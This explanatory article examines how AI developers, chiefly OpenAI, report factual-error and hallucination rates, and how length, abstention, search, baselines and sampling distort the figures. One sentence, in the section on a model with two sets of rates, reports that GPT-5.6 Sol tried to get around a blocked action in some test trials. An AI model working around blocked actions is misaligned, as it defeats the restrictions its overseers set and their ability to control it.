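| Old model | 100 | 300 | 600 | 40% | 10% |
| Replacement A | 100 | 100 | 800 | 20% | 10% |
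| Replacement B | 50 | 350 | 600 | 40% | 5% |

Replacement A halves the any-error rate but prevents no serious errors, while Replacement B halves the serious-error rate but leaves the any-error rate unchanged. Replacement B might have learned to check doses, so that an answer that used to give a dangerous dose now contains only a wrong brand name.

If a developer published only the any-error rate, A would look like a major improvement and B like no improvement. B is probably the better model for a health service. A publisher of quiz books might choose A, because for its purposes an error in a date is as serious as an error in a drug dose.

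The rates can also move in opposite directions. If replacement B gave more background detail in each answer, its any-error rate could rise to 50% while its serious-error rate stayed at 5%. The only fixed relation is that the serious-error rate can't exceed the any-error rate, so a model with a serious-error rate of 10% must have an any-error rate of at least 10%.

### Which rate answers which question

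The claim error rate is the most useful of the three for someone who takes a single fact from an answer, such as the year a bridge opened. In OpenAI's August 2025 test, a randomly chosen claim in a gpt-5-thinking answer had a 4.5% chance of being wrong. A sentence often makes more than one claim, and a sentence with three would have about a 13% chance of containing an error if errors were independent. The rate also averages over easy and hard claims. For an obscure bridge, the opening year may be much more likely to be wrong than the name of the river it crosses.

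Someone who wants to use a whole answer without checking it, for example by pasting it into a newsletter, needs the any-error rate. An editor can also use it to estimate how often a thorough check would find something to correct.

Asking people whether a whole answer is accurate doesn't reliably measure the any-error rate. For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Annotators rated each whole answer on a three-point scale, then checked it section by section. When they disagreed about a section, either with each other or with a language-model grader, medical experts and fact-checkers reviewed it.

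Most answers contained at least one faulty section, but few received low overall ratings. The correlation between an answer's rating and its share of faulty sections was only −0.39, where −1 would mean that ratings fell in a straight line as that share rose. Most of the longer answers with the highest possible rating had at least one faulty section, and several had faults in more than half of their sections. Some prompts deliberately included a false statement, so these results do not measure how often ordinary answers contain errors.

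The annotators seem to have missed most of the errors, since individual annotators found only about a fifth of the sections that were later judged faulty. If they had instead noticed the errors and considered them too small to matter, a rating of the whole answer would be closer to a serious-error rate. The errors were not all trivial, as the medical experts saw a major error in 35% of their initial judgments on the disputed sections.

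The serious-error rate is the best starting point for estimating harm. At the August 2025 rates, a million answers to prompts like OpenAI's would include about 220,000 with a major error if o3 wrote them, and about 48,000 if gpt-5-thinking did. The number of people harmed would be smaller, because many users would notice the error or never act on it.

The first formula also works for a series of answers. If a user asks ten questions and the answers are independent, the chance that at least one contains a major error is 92% with o3 and 39% with gpt-5-thinking. In practice, someone who asks ten questions about the same illness is likely to get either several answers with major errors or none. As with claims in an answer, this clustering means that fewer users see a major error, but those who do see more of them.

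None of these system cards gives all three rates. The GPT-5 card and its December 2025 update leave out the any-error rate, and OpenAI's August 2026 card leaves out the serious-error rate. A developer that has graded every claim for truth and severity could publish all three without further grading, along with the share of answers that contain one, two, or three or more errors. Readers could then see how much the errors cluster instead of assuming they are independent.

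## Answer length, abstention and web search: how a rate can fall without the model knowing more

Even if a developer publishes all three rates, readers may not be able to tell why they fell. A new model might make fewer errors because it knows more. It might also make fewer because it writes shorter answers, says "I don't know" more often, or had web search or more time to reason during the test. Users may welcome any of these changes, but each has a drawback that the error rate doesn't measure.

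### Shorter answers

If each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, the formula for independent errors gives these any-error rates for answers of different lengths:

| Claims per answer | Any-error rate | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 26% | 9.7 |
| 20 | 46% | 19.4 |

A developer that trains a model to make 10 claims per answer instead of 20 therefore cuts the any-error rate by 42%, although each claim is as likely to be wrong as before. The user also gets half as many correct facts.

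The claim error rate can fall too, if the model drops its riskiest claims. Suppose a model describes a small museum in 20 claims. Sixteen are easy, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. The other four are obscure details, such as the name of the first director, and each has an 11% chance. If a new version leaves out the obscure details, the claim error rate falls from 3% to 1%, and the any-error rate falls from 47% to 15%. The average answer has 0.44 fewer wrong claims, but also 3.56 fewer correct ones. A tourist would probably prefer the shorter answer, but a historian might want the obscure details.

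OpenAI publishes average answer lengths for HealthBench, its test of health answers, but not for its hallucination tests. In the August 2026 card, OpenAI reports that HealthBench answers from GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,514 characters, 21% fewer than those from GPT-5.5 Instant, and that factual error rates fell by roughly 60%. If answers in the hallucination tests had also become 21% shorter and made 21% fewer claims, this alone would have cut the any-error rate by at most 21%, so most of the improvement would need another explanation.

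Answer length on one set of prompts doesn't reliably predict length on another, though. On HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians, the newer model's answers were 4% longer. The launch page for the previous release, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), calls the model's answers "tighter", but according to OpenAI's card for the model, its HealthBench answers were 11% longer than its predecessor's.

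OpenAI adjusts its HealthBench scores for length. Longer answers tend to score higher because they have more chances to include something that earns points, so OpenAI deducts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. It estimated the size of this effect by running several models at different verbosity settings. Any-error rates favor short answers instead, but OpenAI describes no length adjustment for them.

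A developer could use the same method for factual errors. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) describes a setting that makes answers shorter or longer and shows its effect on the question "Why is the sky blue?" The low setting produces one short paragraph, while the high setting also covers sunsets, haze and the skies of Mars, and each addition could contain an error. Comparing two models at settings that produce similar numbers of claims would remove most of the effect of length.

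Short answers can still be inaccurate. In *HalluScore* (2026), a test with Arabic questions, o3's answers averaged about five words, yet more than 80% contained factual hallucinations. Claude Opus's answers averaged about 25 words, and 33% contained factual hallucinations. Among the more accurate models, those that wrote longer answers tended to give more answers that were only partly wrong.

### Measures that credit coverage

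Reporting the number of correct claims per answer is the simplest way to show how much correct information is lost when answers are shorter. In OpenAI's August 2025 test, this number was 13% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o. It needs to appear beside an error rate, because a developer that tried only to maximize it would end up with a model that pads its answers.

The LongFact benchmark comes with a score that combines accuracy and coverage, called F1@K. Let *S* be the number of claims in an answer that the evidence supports and *N* the number that it does not support. The tester chooses *K*, the number of correct facts a user is assumed to want. Then:

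precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

recall = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is greater than *K*

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If *S* is zero, the score is zero. Otherwise the formula gives the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. Three invented answers to the same question show how much depends on *K*:

| Answer | Claim error rate | F1@K with *K* = 20 | F1@K with *K* = 5 |
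|---|---|---|---|
| 5 claims, all correct | 0% | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 20 claims, 19 correct | 5% | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 40 claims, 32 correct | 20% | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The error-free answer ranks first with *K* at 5 but last with *K* at 20, behind an answer in which a fifth of the claims are wrong. The LongFact paper uses values of 64 and 178, far more facts than most chat questions call for. If someone asks when a bridge opened and the model replies with just the correct year, the answer scores 0.03 with *K* at 64.

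F1@K also gives zero both to "I don't know" and to an answer whose claims are all false. A model therefore gets its highest score by always guessing, as it does on many short-answer tests.

### What SimpleQA shows about abstention

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with one correct answer. One asks in which years the Mexican politician Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. OpenAI uses it to compare two small reasoning models that could not search the web. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of the questions, was right on 22% and wrong on 26%. The older one, o4-mini, abstained on 1%, was right on 24% and wrong on 75%.

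The newer model's error rate is 65% lower, even though it gave slightly fewer correct answers. If o4-mini had answered a random 48% of the questions, it would have been right on about 12% of all questions and wrong on 36%. The newer model was right on 22%, so it was fairly good at recognizing which questions it could answer, which is useful but different from knowing more facts.

The GPT-5 card has SimpleQA results for seven models. In this table, the abstention rate is whatever remains after subtracting right and wrong answers, and the last column is the share of attempted questions that the model got right:

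| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 26% |

The two models with the lowest error rates, mini and nano, also gave the fewest correct answers. Nano is wrong less often than gpt-5-thinking mainly because it declines most of the questions, and when it does answer, it is wrong about three quarters of the time.

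### The argument that tests reward guessing

A September 2025 paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech argues that models keep guessing because tests reward it. Some false statements start in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the paper's theory predicts that a pretrained model will invent at least 20% of birthdays.

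Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point it could not get by abstaining. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to select models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for abstaining. It concludes that adding a few hallucination tests will not help much unless the main tests also change.

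The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. For a model with probability *p* of being right, the expected score from answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*, so the model does best to answer when it is confident enough and abstain otherwise. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50%, three points at 75% (the paper misprints this as two) and nine at 90%.

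With a penalty of one point per error, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 points per 100 SimpleQA questions and o4-mini would score −51. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would score zero and beat both. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error is enough to put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead of o4-mini.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) developed the proposal in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and tested it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers a SimpleQA question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the method reduced both errors and accuracy for all four models, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the question included the amount of credit for abstaining, the method improved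 every model's score at every level of credit.

Even when told the scoring rule, the models remained overconfident, although they abstained more as the penalty rose. Kalai and colleagues report that without the checking method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points.

The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage a useful method, but it does not show that changing the main benchmarks would make chat models hallucinate less, because nobody trained a model on the new scores. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives more direct evidence about training. In its method, the model states its confidence and loses points equal to the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 90% confident and wrong loses 0.81 points, while one that is 20% confident and wrong loses 0.04.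 The method improved accuracy and the match between stated confidence and actual success.

Benchmarks may explain less than the argument suggests. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its accuracy on SimpleQA was lower than its predecessor's, so accuracy scores do not force developers to favor guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that a model will learn to fabricate details if the training reward favors long, confident answers. Changing the benchmarks would not remove that incentive.

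Real users also rarely state a threshold. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented meaning for an acronym is less harmful than a false capacity limit for an elevator. A model might follow stated thresholds perfectly in a test and still choose a poor one when a user just asks how many people an elevator can hold.

### Abstentions and hedged claims on real prompts

Tests on real prompts usually have the opposite problem from accuracy tests, because a model can lower its any-error rate by abstaining. Suppose an old model answers 1,000 prompts and 200 of its answers contain an error. A new version abstains on 300 of those prompts, 120 that the old model got wrong and 180 that it got right, and gives the same answers to the rest. It makes an error on 80 prompts, so the any-error rate across all 1,000 falls from 20% to 8%, a relative reduction of 60%. Among the 700 prompts it answers, the rate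 is 11%, a relative reduction of 43%. The number of correct answers falls from 800 to 620.

A developer should report the abstention rate and give the any-error rate both as a share of all responses (including abstentions) and as a share of attempted answers. The rate over all responses shows how often users receive a false statement, and the rate over attempted answers shows how far they can trust an answer when the model gives one. The developer should count safety refusals separately, because they are weak evidence of what the model knows.

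In the May 2026 card, OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 Instant in two ways on a test of biology laboratory knowledge, because the model sometimes declined to answer fully. The model just exceeded the experts' score of 80% when those responses counted as successes, but fell short under the original scoring.

Long answers often contain partial abstentions, such as "I don't know when the bridge opened, but Jane Smith designed it." The grader should check the claim about the designer and count the answer as attempted. If the user asked only for the opening year, the grader should also record that the answer did not address the question. Otherwise a model could avoid hard questions by answering easier ones, and the results would not show it.

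Graders need a rule for hedged claims. "The bridge probably opened in 1987" is hard to call false even if the bridge opened in 1991. If a grader accepts every hedged claim, a model can lower its error rate by adding "probably" to everything. But a model gets no credit for accurately expressing uncertainty if the grader ignores hedges.

A reasonable solution is to check the facts in both hedged and unhedged claims but count their errors separately. The developer can also report how often hedged claims are right. Hedges help the user decide which facts to check if, for example, 97% of flat statements but only 60% of hedged ones are right, but they add nothing if both figures are 97%. The serious-error rate should include hedged errors, because a user who is wrongly told that the daily limit for paracetamol is "probably 8 grams" may still take 8 grams.

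### Web search on and off

The GPT-5 card includes results for the same public prompts with and without web search. The charts, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and its counterpart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, give claim error rates for LongFact's two kinds of question, about concepts and objects, and for FActScore's biographies. In each cell below, the first figure is with search and the second without:

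| Model | Concepts | Objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.7% / 1.1% | 0.8% / 1.4% | 1.0% / 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.6% / 0.9% | 0.8% / 1.8% | 1.0% / 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% / 0.9% | 1.9% / 3.1% | 2.1% / 7.8% |
| o3 | 4.5% / 5.9% | 5.1% / 7.9% | 5.7% / 24.2% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% / 2.3% | 4.1% / 9.6% | 5.1% / 37.7% |
| gpt-5-main | Not shown / 0.8% | Not shown / 1.3% | Not shown / 6.9% |
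| GPT-4o | Not shown / 0.9% | Not shown / 1.1% | Not shown / 5.6% |

On biographies, turning on search cut o4-mini's claim error rate by 86%, from 37.7% to 5.1%. With search off, replacing o3 with gpt-5-thinking cut the rate by 85%. Changing a setting can therefore have as large an effect as moving to a new generation of models. Search made much less difference on questions about broad concepts, where o4-mini's error rate was slightly higher with search than without.

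The results for the small models also show that a claim error rate is a poor measure of knowledge. Without search, gpt-5-thinking-mini had the same error rate on biographies as gpt-5-thinking, although it answered far fewer SimpleQA questions correctly (22% against 55%). It probably left out details it was unsure of. The number of claims per answer would help to check this, but the charts do not include it. Without that number, it is also hard to explain why GPT-4o, the oldest model in the table, did about as well as gpt-5-thinking on both LongFact sets when neither used search.

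Whether the rate with browsing or the rate without it matters more depends on the user. OpenAI notes in the card that ChatGPT has browsing on by default, while many requests from software built on its models do not use it. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, which reposts part of a report from *Nature*, reports a test of citations without internet access. GPT-5 fabricated or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o, but still got 39% wrong.

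Search can also change how often a model abstains. In *WebGPT* (2021), an early experiment with web browsing, GPT-3 without browsing answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions in a truthfulness test under one set of instructions. The browsing version almost always tried to answer, but sometimes quoted unreliable sources. A model with search turned on may not use it for every prompt, so a developer should also report how often it searched. A model that searches for half of the prompts will probably have a different error rate from one that searches for all of them.

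### Reasoning effort

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and a setting controls how much of this they do. More reasoning gives a model more chances to detect a mistake, but makes the user wait longer.

OpenAI's launch page for developers also reports results on the three public tests without search, at high reasoning effort. GPT-5's claim error rate on biographies was 2.8%, compared with 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking in the system card, which does not give the effort setting for its charts. Extra reasoning may explain the difference, but some of it could be chance. For o4-mini, the rate on biographies was a percentage point higher on the launch page than in the system card.

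In the August 2026 card, OpenAI says it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because these account for most use, and tests dangerous capabilities at maximum effort. It reports hallucinations in a separate section and does not give the setting there. It seems likely that the hallucination tests also used the lowest setting, but subscribers can choose higher effort with a slider, and their error rates may differ.

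The size of an improvement can also depend on the setting. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model's factual gains over GPT-5.6 Sol are "particularly pronounced at very low latency and reasoning settings". Suppose the any-error rate falls from 30% to 15% at low effort and from 12% to 10% at high effort. Users would see a 50% reduction at low effort and a 17% reduction at high effort. If the developer compared the old model at low effort with the new one at high effort, the reduction would appear to be 67%.

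### The figures an error rate needs beside it

A reader can interpret an error rate if the developer also reports, for each model, the abstention rate, the number of correct claims per attempted answer, the share of errors that were hedged, and the search and reasoning settings. Here is what such a report might look like for two versions of an invented model:

| Figure | Old version | New version |
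|---|---|---|
| Any-error rate, all answers | 30% | 15% |
| Abstention rate | 1% | 20% |
| Any-error rate, attempted answers | 30% | 19% |
| Correct claims per attempted answer | 12 | 7 |
| Claim error rate | 3% | 3% |
| Share of wrong claims that were hedged | 10% | 10% |
| Web search | On, used for 60% of prompts | On, used for 60% of prompts |
| Reasoning effort | Low | Low |

The table shows that the new version's claims are no more reliable than before, although the first row alone would support an announcement that it makes errors half as often. The new version abstains on a fifth of the prompts, and when it answers, it gives five fewer correct facts.

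## How to read a developer's reported reduction

A developer announcing a new model usually gives one percentage, the relative reduction in errors compared with an earlier model. To interpret it, a reader has to find out which models the developer compared, which prompts it used and what it counted. OpenAI has changed both its prompts and what it counts several times since GPT-5.

### OpenAI's reductions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.1

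The table lists the reductions OpenAI has reported since December 2025. The GPT-5.2 rates come from Aigazine, a website that reported figures from OpenAI's system card. The GPT-6.1 Sol rates come from *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* (Schenck, 2026). For those two models, the percentage reductions can be calculated from the absolute rates in brackets.

| New model and baseline | Prompts | What OpenAI counted | Reduction |
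|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking against GPT-5.1 Thinking | Resembling ChatGPT conversations | Wrong claims | 47% (1.5% to 0.8%) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking against GPT-5.1 Thinking | Resembling ChatGPT conversations | Answers with a major error | 34% (8.8% to 5.8%) |
| GPT-5.3 Instant against earlier models | High-stakes | Hallucination rate | 26.8% with search, 19.7% without |
| GPT-5.5 Instant against GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes | Wrong claims | 52.5% |
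| GPT-5.5 Instant against GPT-5.3 Instant | User-flagged | Wrong claims | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) against GPT-5.5 | User-flagged | Answers with any error | "Slightly fewer" |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) against GPT-5.5 Instant | Fact-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes | Wrong claims; answers with any error | Roughly 60% on all three sets |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) against GPT-5.5 Instant | Fact-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes | Wrong claims; answers with any error | Over 60% on high-stakes prompts, roughly 30% on the others |
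| GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol | User-flagged | Answers with any error | "Substantially fewer" |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna against GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | User-flagged | Answers with any error | "Substantially fewer" |
| GPT-6.1 Sol against GPT-6 Sol | Unclear | Answers with any error, at lower effort | 32% (11.4% to 7.7%) |

Two later releases add little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card from October 7, lists only one test under hallucinations, which again uses user-flagged conversations. The contents list of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 17, includes no section on factuality, though the launch pages for GPT-6 Sol and Luna and for GPT-6.1 Sol each have one.

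A reported reduction can depend on whether the model could use search. GPT-5.3 Instant cut errors by about a quarter with search and about a fifth without it. In the August card, OpenAI says the grader had web access but doesn't say whether the tested models did.

### From major errors to any error

For GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI counted answers with at least one major error. By July 2026 it was counting answers with an error of any size. The December 2025 card appears to be the last in this series to report major errors separately.

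OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5 had already left out the word "major", so that page and the August 2026 card use almost the same phrase for two different counts.

Comparing reductions on different measures can make progress look slower than it was. The share of answers with a major error fell by 78% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, and the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol fell by roughly 60%. But the share of answers with any error fell by only an estimated 58% or so from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, so the two steps could be about equal on the same measure.

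In the August card, OpenAI also summarizes six reductions for Sol, from two measures on three prompt sets, as "roughly 60%". The individual reductions vary somewhat. DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* reports a 68% reduction in the share of high-stakes answers with an error.

Similar reductions on both measures mean that Sol's claim error rates were fairly low even on these hard prompts, its errors clustered in a few answers, or its answers became shorter. For example, suppose each answer has ten claims and errors are independent. If the claim error rate falls by 60%, from 10% to 4%, the share of answers with any error falls from 65% to 34%, a reduction of 49%. If the claim error rate falls by the same 60%, but from 2% to 0.8%, the share falls from 18% to 8%, a reduction of 58%.

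### One model with two sets of rates

The strongest reason not to compare rates from different cards is that OpenAI has published very different rates for the same model. OpenAI gave the first set for GPT-5 Thinking in August 2025, and Aigazine reports the second from the December card:

| GPT-5 Thinking | August 2025 card | December 2025 card |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Answers with a major error | 4.8% | 7.3% |

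The claim error rate fell by three quarters while the share of answers with a major error rose by half. If the model had simply got better or worse, both rates would probably have moved in the same direction, so the test must have changed.

In August, the average answer had about 7.5 claims. If that were still true in December, a claim error rate of 1.1% would mean about 0.083 wrong claims per answer. For 7.3% of answers to contain a major error, almost 90% of those wrong claims would have to be major, compared with an estimated 14% in August. More likely, the answers were longer or the grader divided them into more claims. The grader may also have become more willing to call an error major.

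Mixing figures from the two cards can lead to opposite conclusions about GPT-5.2 Thinking. Its claim error rate of 0.8% in the December card is 82% lower than GPT-5 Thinking's rate in the August card, but its major-error rate of 5.8% is 21% higher. Within the December card, its claim error rate is 27% lower than GPT-5 Thinking's and its major-error rate is 21% lower.

Even a small revision to a test can change its results. In the GPT-6 Astra card of September 3, 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked action in 5% of trials. On September 22 it added results from a "slightly updated" version of the test, and the figure for the same model was 7.3%. That test measures whether a model obeys restrictions rather than whether its answers are factual, but a change of this size in a hallucination test could hide a real improvement.

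OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards, and it has had the same problem itself. In the July card, it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts of GPT-5.5's behavior in real use because it had since changed the method.

### The choice of baseline

A reduction also depends on how good the older model was. According to Aigazine's figures, GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than GPT-5 Thinking, with a major error in 8.8% of answers instead of 7.3%. GPT-5.2 Thinking therefore reduced that share by 34% compared with GPT-5.1 Thinking, but by only 21% compared with GPT-5 Thinking. Comparing a new model with the one it replaces is normal practice and useful to someone switching from GPT-5.1, but part of the 34% reduction only reversed the increase in errors from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

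In its July card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made "slightly fewer" errors than GPT-5.5 on user-flagged conversations. In its August card, it reported a reduction of roughly 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of conversations. The August model was an updated version, but the baseline had also changed, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Instant, which handled everyday chats at the time.

Both results could be true even if the update had made no difference. For example, if GPT-5.5 Instant made an error in 50% of these answers, GPT-5.5 in 22% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 20%, Sol's error rate would be 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's and 9% lower than GPT-5.5's. OpenAI does not say how much of the August result came from the update.

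In the August release, Plus and Pro subscribers received Sol, while free users received a new default model, evidently Luna. The relevant reduction for a free user asking ordinary factual questions was therefore roughly 30%, not 60%. People using ChatGPT Work or Codex, the company's coding tool, stayed on the July versions, so neither figure applied to them.

Different prompts can even give opposite results. OpenAI's discussion of its July replay of ordinary traffic implies that fabricated facts became somewhat more common with GPT-5.6 Sol, even though errors on flagged conversations became slightly rarer. The increase was not among the changes OpenAI identified as statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that fabrication got worse. Still, a reduction in errors on flagged conversations doesn't guarantee fewer errors of every kind.

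### Shorter answers from GPT-6 Sol and Luna

OpenAI describes the GPT-6 models in nearly identical terms. Astra, Sol and Luna all make "substantially fewer" factual errors on flagged conversations than the GPT-5.6 models it compared them with. The lengths of their answers to health questions suggest that the reasons may differ:

| New model and baseline | Average length on HealthBench, in characters | Change in length | Change in HealthBench score, adjusted for length |
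|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 to 1,760 | Almost none | Up 1.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol against GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 to 977 | Down 45% | Down 3.8 points |
| GPT-6 Luna against GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,930 to 1,255 | Down 35% | Down 1.3 points |

If GPT-6 Sol's answers to flagged conversations also became 45% shorter and made 45% fewer claims, the number of wrong claims per answer would fall by 45% even if each claim were as likely to be wrong as before. The share of answers with any error would fall by nearly as much if it was low to begin with. Shorter answers could therefore account for most of a substantial reduction. Astra's answers barely changed in length, so its improvement is harder to explain this way.

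OpenAI links Sol and Luna's lower scores to their shorter answers, which cover fewer of the details that HealthBench rewards. On this evidence, Astra's reduction is a stronger sign of better accuracy than Sol's, although the card uses the same adverb for both.

### Why reductions do not multiply

It is tempting to combine successive announcements. OpenAI reported reductions on high-stakes prompts of 26.8% for GPT-5.3 Instant, 52.5% for GPT-5.5 Instant and, according to DataNorth, 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each applied to what remained after the last, the share of errors left would be:

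0.732 × 0.475 × 0.32 = 0.11

That would be a total reduction of 89%. But the 52.5% concerns wrong claims, while the 68% concerns answers with at least one error.

A reduction in the claim error rate can't be multiplied by a reduction in the any-error rate to get a total reduction in either. Suppose an old model writes answers of 30 claims, and 10% of the claims are wrong. A second model halves the claim error rate to 5%, and a third halves the second model's any-error rate, still with 30 claims per answer. Multiplying the two reductions gives a total of 75%, but if errors are independent, that figure is wrong for both measures. The any-error rate falls from 96% to 79% to about 40%, a total reduction of 59%, while the claim error rate falls from 10% to about 1.7%, a reduction of 83%.

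The version of GPT-5.5 Instant at the end of one comparison in the chain is also probably different from the version at the start of the next. OpenAI released the model in May 2026 and updated it in June. In the August card, OpenAI uses the June version as the baseline in its tests of disallowed content, and probably in its hallucination tests too. If the June update changed how often the model made errors, the chain would leave out that change.

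A chain of announced improvements would also leave out any release that did worse than the one before it, as GPT-5.1 Thinking did compared with GPT-5 Thinking. The reliable way to measure progress over several releases is to run the oldest and newest models on the same prompts with the same grader.

### Relative and absolute reductions

Readers can't tell from a relative reduction how common errors were to begin with. A model's any-error rate falls by 60% whether it drops from 50% to 20% or from 1% to 0.4%, but users see 300 fewer faulty answers in every 1,000 in the first case and six fewer in the second.

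The same result can also sound large or small depending on whether the developer describes the failures or the successes. Between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of answers with errors fell by 32%, or 3.7 percentage points. The share without errors rose from 88.6% to 92.3%, a relative increase of 4%. All these figures are correct, but an announcement giving only the 32% would probably impress more readers than one giving only the 4%.

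In the July card, OpenAI gives a good example of reporting both the relative change and the absolute rates. It forecast a 40% relative rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07%, or about two more cases in every 10,000. It called the relative increase notable but the absolute rate low.

When rates are small, rounding also makes the relative change between them imprecise. The same card describes a fall from 0.03% to 0.02% as "roughly 40%", although the rounded rates give 33%. For GPT-5.2, rounding alone makes the published claim error rates of 1.5% and 0.8% consistent with any reduction from 41% to 52%, because the unrounded rates could be anywhere from 1.45% to 1.55% and from 0.75% to 0.85%.

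### How many answers a comparison needs

Chance adds more uncertainty. A different sample of prompts would give different error rates, and so would a second run on the same prompts, because the models' answers vary between runs. The usual standard is to use enough prompts to detect a real difference of the expected size at least 80% of the time, while finding a difference between two equally good models only 5% of the time.

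For two separate samples of the same size, the number of answers needed from each model is approximately:

*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

Here *a* is the old model's error rate and *b* is the new model's. The number 7.85 comes from the two chosen percentages. The formula squares the gap between the rates, so halving the gap requires about four times as many answers if the rest of the formula stays the same.

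Comparing two models is usually more reliable when both answer the same prompts. Otherwise, one model may look worse than it is because it happened to get more of the prompts that are hard for every model. When the prompts are the same, the comparison depends on those where exactly one model makes an error, which statisticians analyze with McNemar's test.

The last column of this table assumes that 80% of the new model's errors are on prompts that the old model also got wrong:

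| Any-error rate | Relative reduction | Answers per model, different prompts | Answers per model, same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 8% | 60% | 130 | 80 |
| 20% to 10% | 50% | 200 | 110 |
| 20% to 14% | 30% | 610 | 250 |
| 2% to 1% | 50% | 2,300 | 1,100 |

Detecting that an error rate has halved takes more than ten times as many answers when the rate starts at 2% as when it starts at 20%. Hard prompts produce more errors, so they make a reduction easier to detect.

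Using the same prompts for both models helps less if the models tend to fail on different ones. If their errors are unrelated, the number of answers needed is about the same as with different prompts. For its forecasts of disallowed content, OpenAI tried a method that accounts for shared prompts and found that it didn't meaningfully change the margins of error. Those behaviors are very rare, so two runs may seldom fail on the same prompt.

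Detecting a reduction also takes far fewer answers than measuring it precisely. Suppose an old model makes errors in 40 of 200 answers and a new one in 20 of 200. The reduction is 50%, and the difference is statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 18% to 70%. With 2,000 answers from each model, the interval would still be 41% to 57%. Figures such as 26.8% and 52.5% are therefore probably less precise than they look, since precision to a decimal place would require a far larger test.

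A developer that makes many comparisons will also find some differences by luck. The August card reports 12 comparisons, covering two models, three prompt sets and two measures. If nothing had changed and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level. Luck can't plausibly explain reductions of roughly 60% on every set, but an announcement that mentions only the best of several results deserves more skepticism.

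### How headlines change the claim

Some press coverage of GPT-5 described it as wrong about 10% of the time. That figure comes from OpenAI's finding that 9.6% of gpt-5-main's claims were incorrect. Most readers would take "10% of the time" to mean one answer in ten. That happens to be roughly right for major errors, which appeared in 11.6% of the model's answers in the same test. It is probably far too low for errors of any size, which affected an estimated 48% of answers.

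The reverse mistake is to report a drop in faulty answers as a drop in errors. The summary of DataNorth's article on the August update reports 68% fewer factual errors, while the body reports 68% fewer answers with an error. Suppose an old model gives 100 faulty answers, 60 with one error and 40 with four, for a total of 220 errors. A new model gives only 32 faulty answers, but each has four errors, for a total of 128. Faulty answers have fallen by 68%, but errors have fallen by only 42%.

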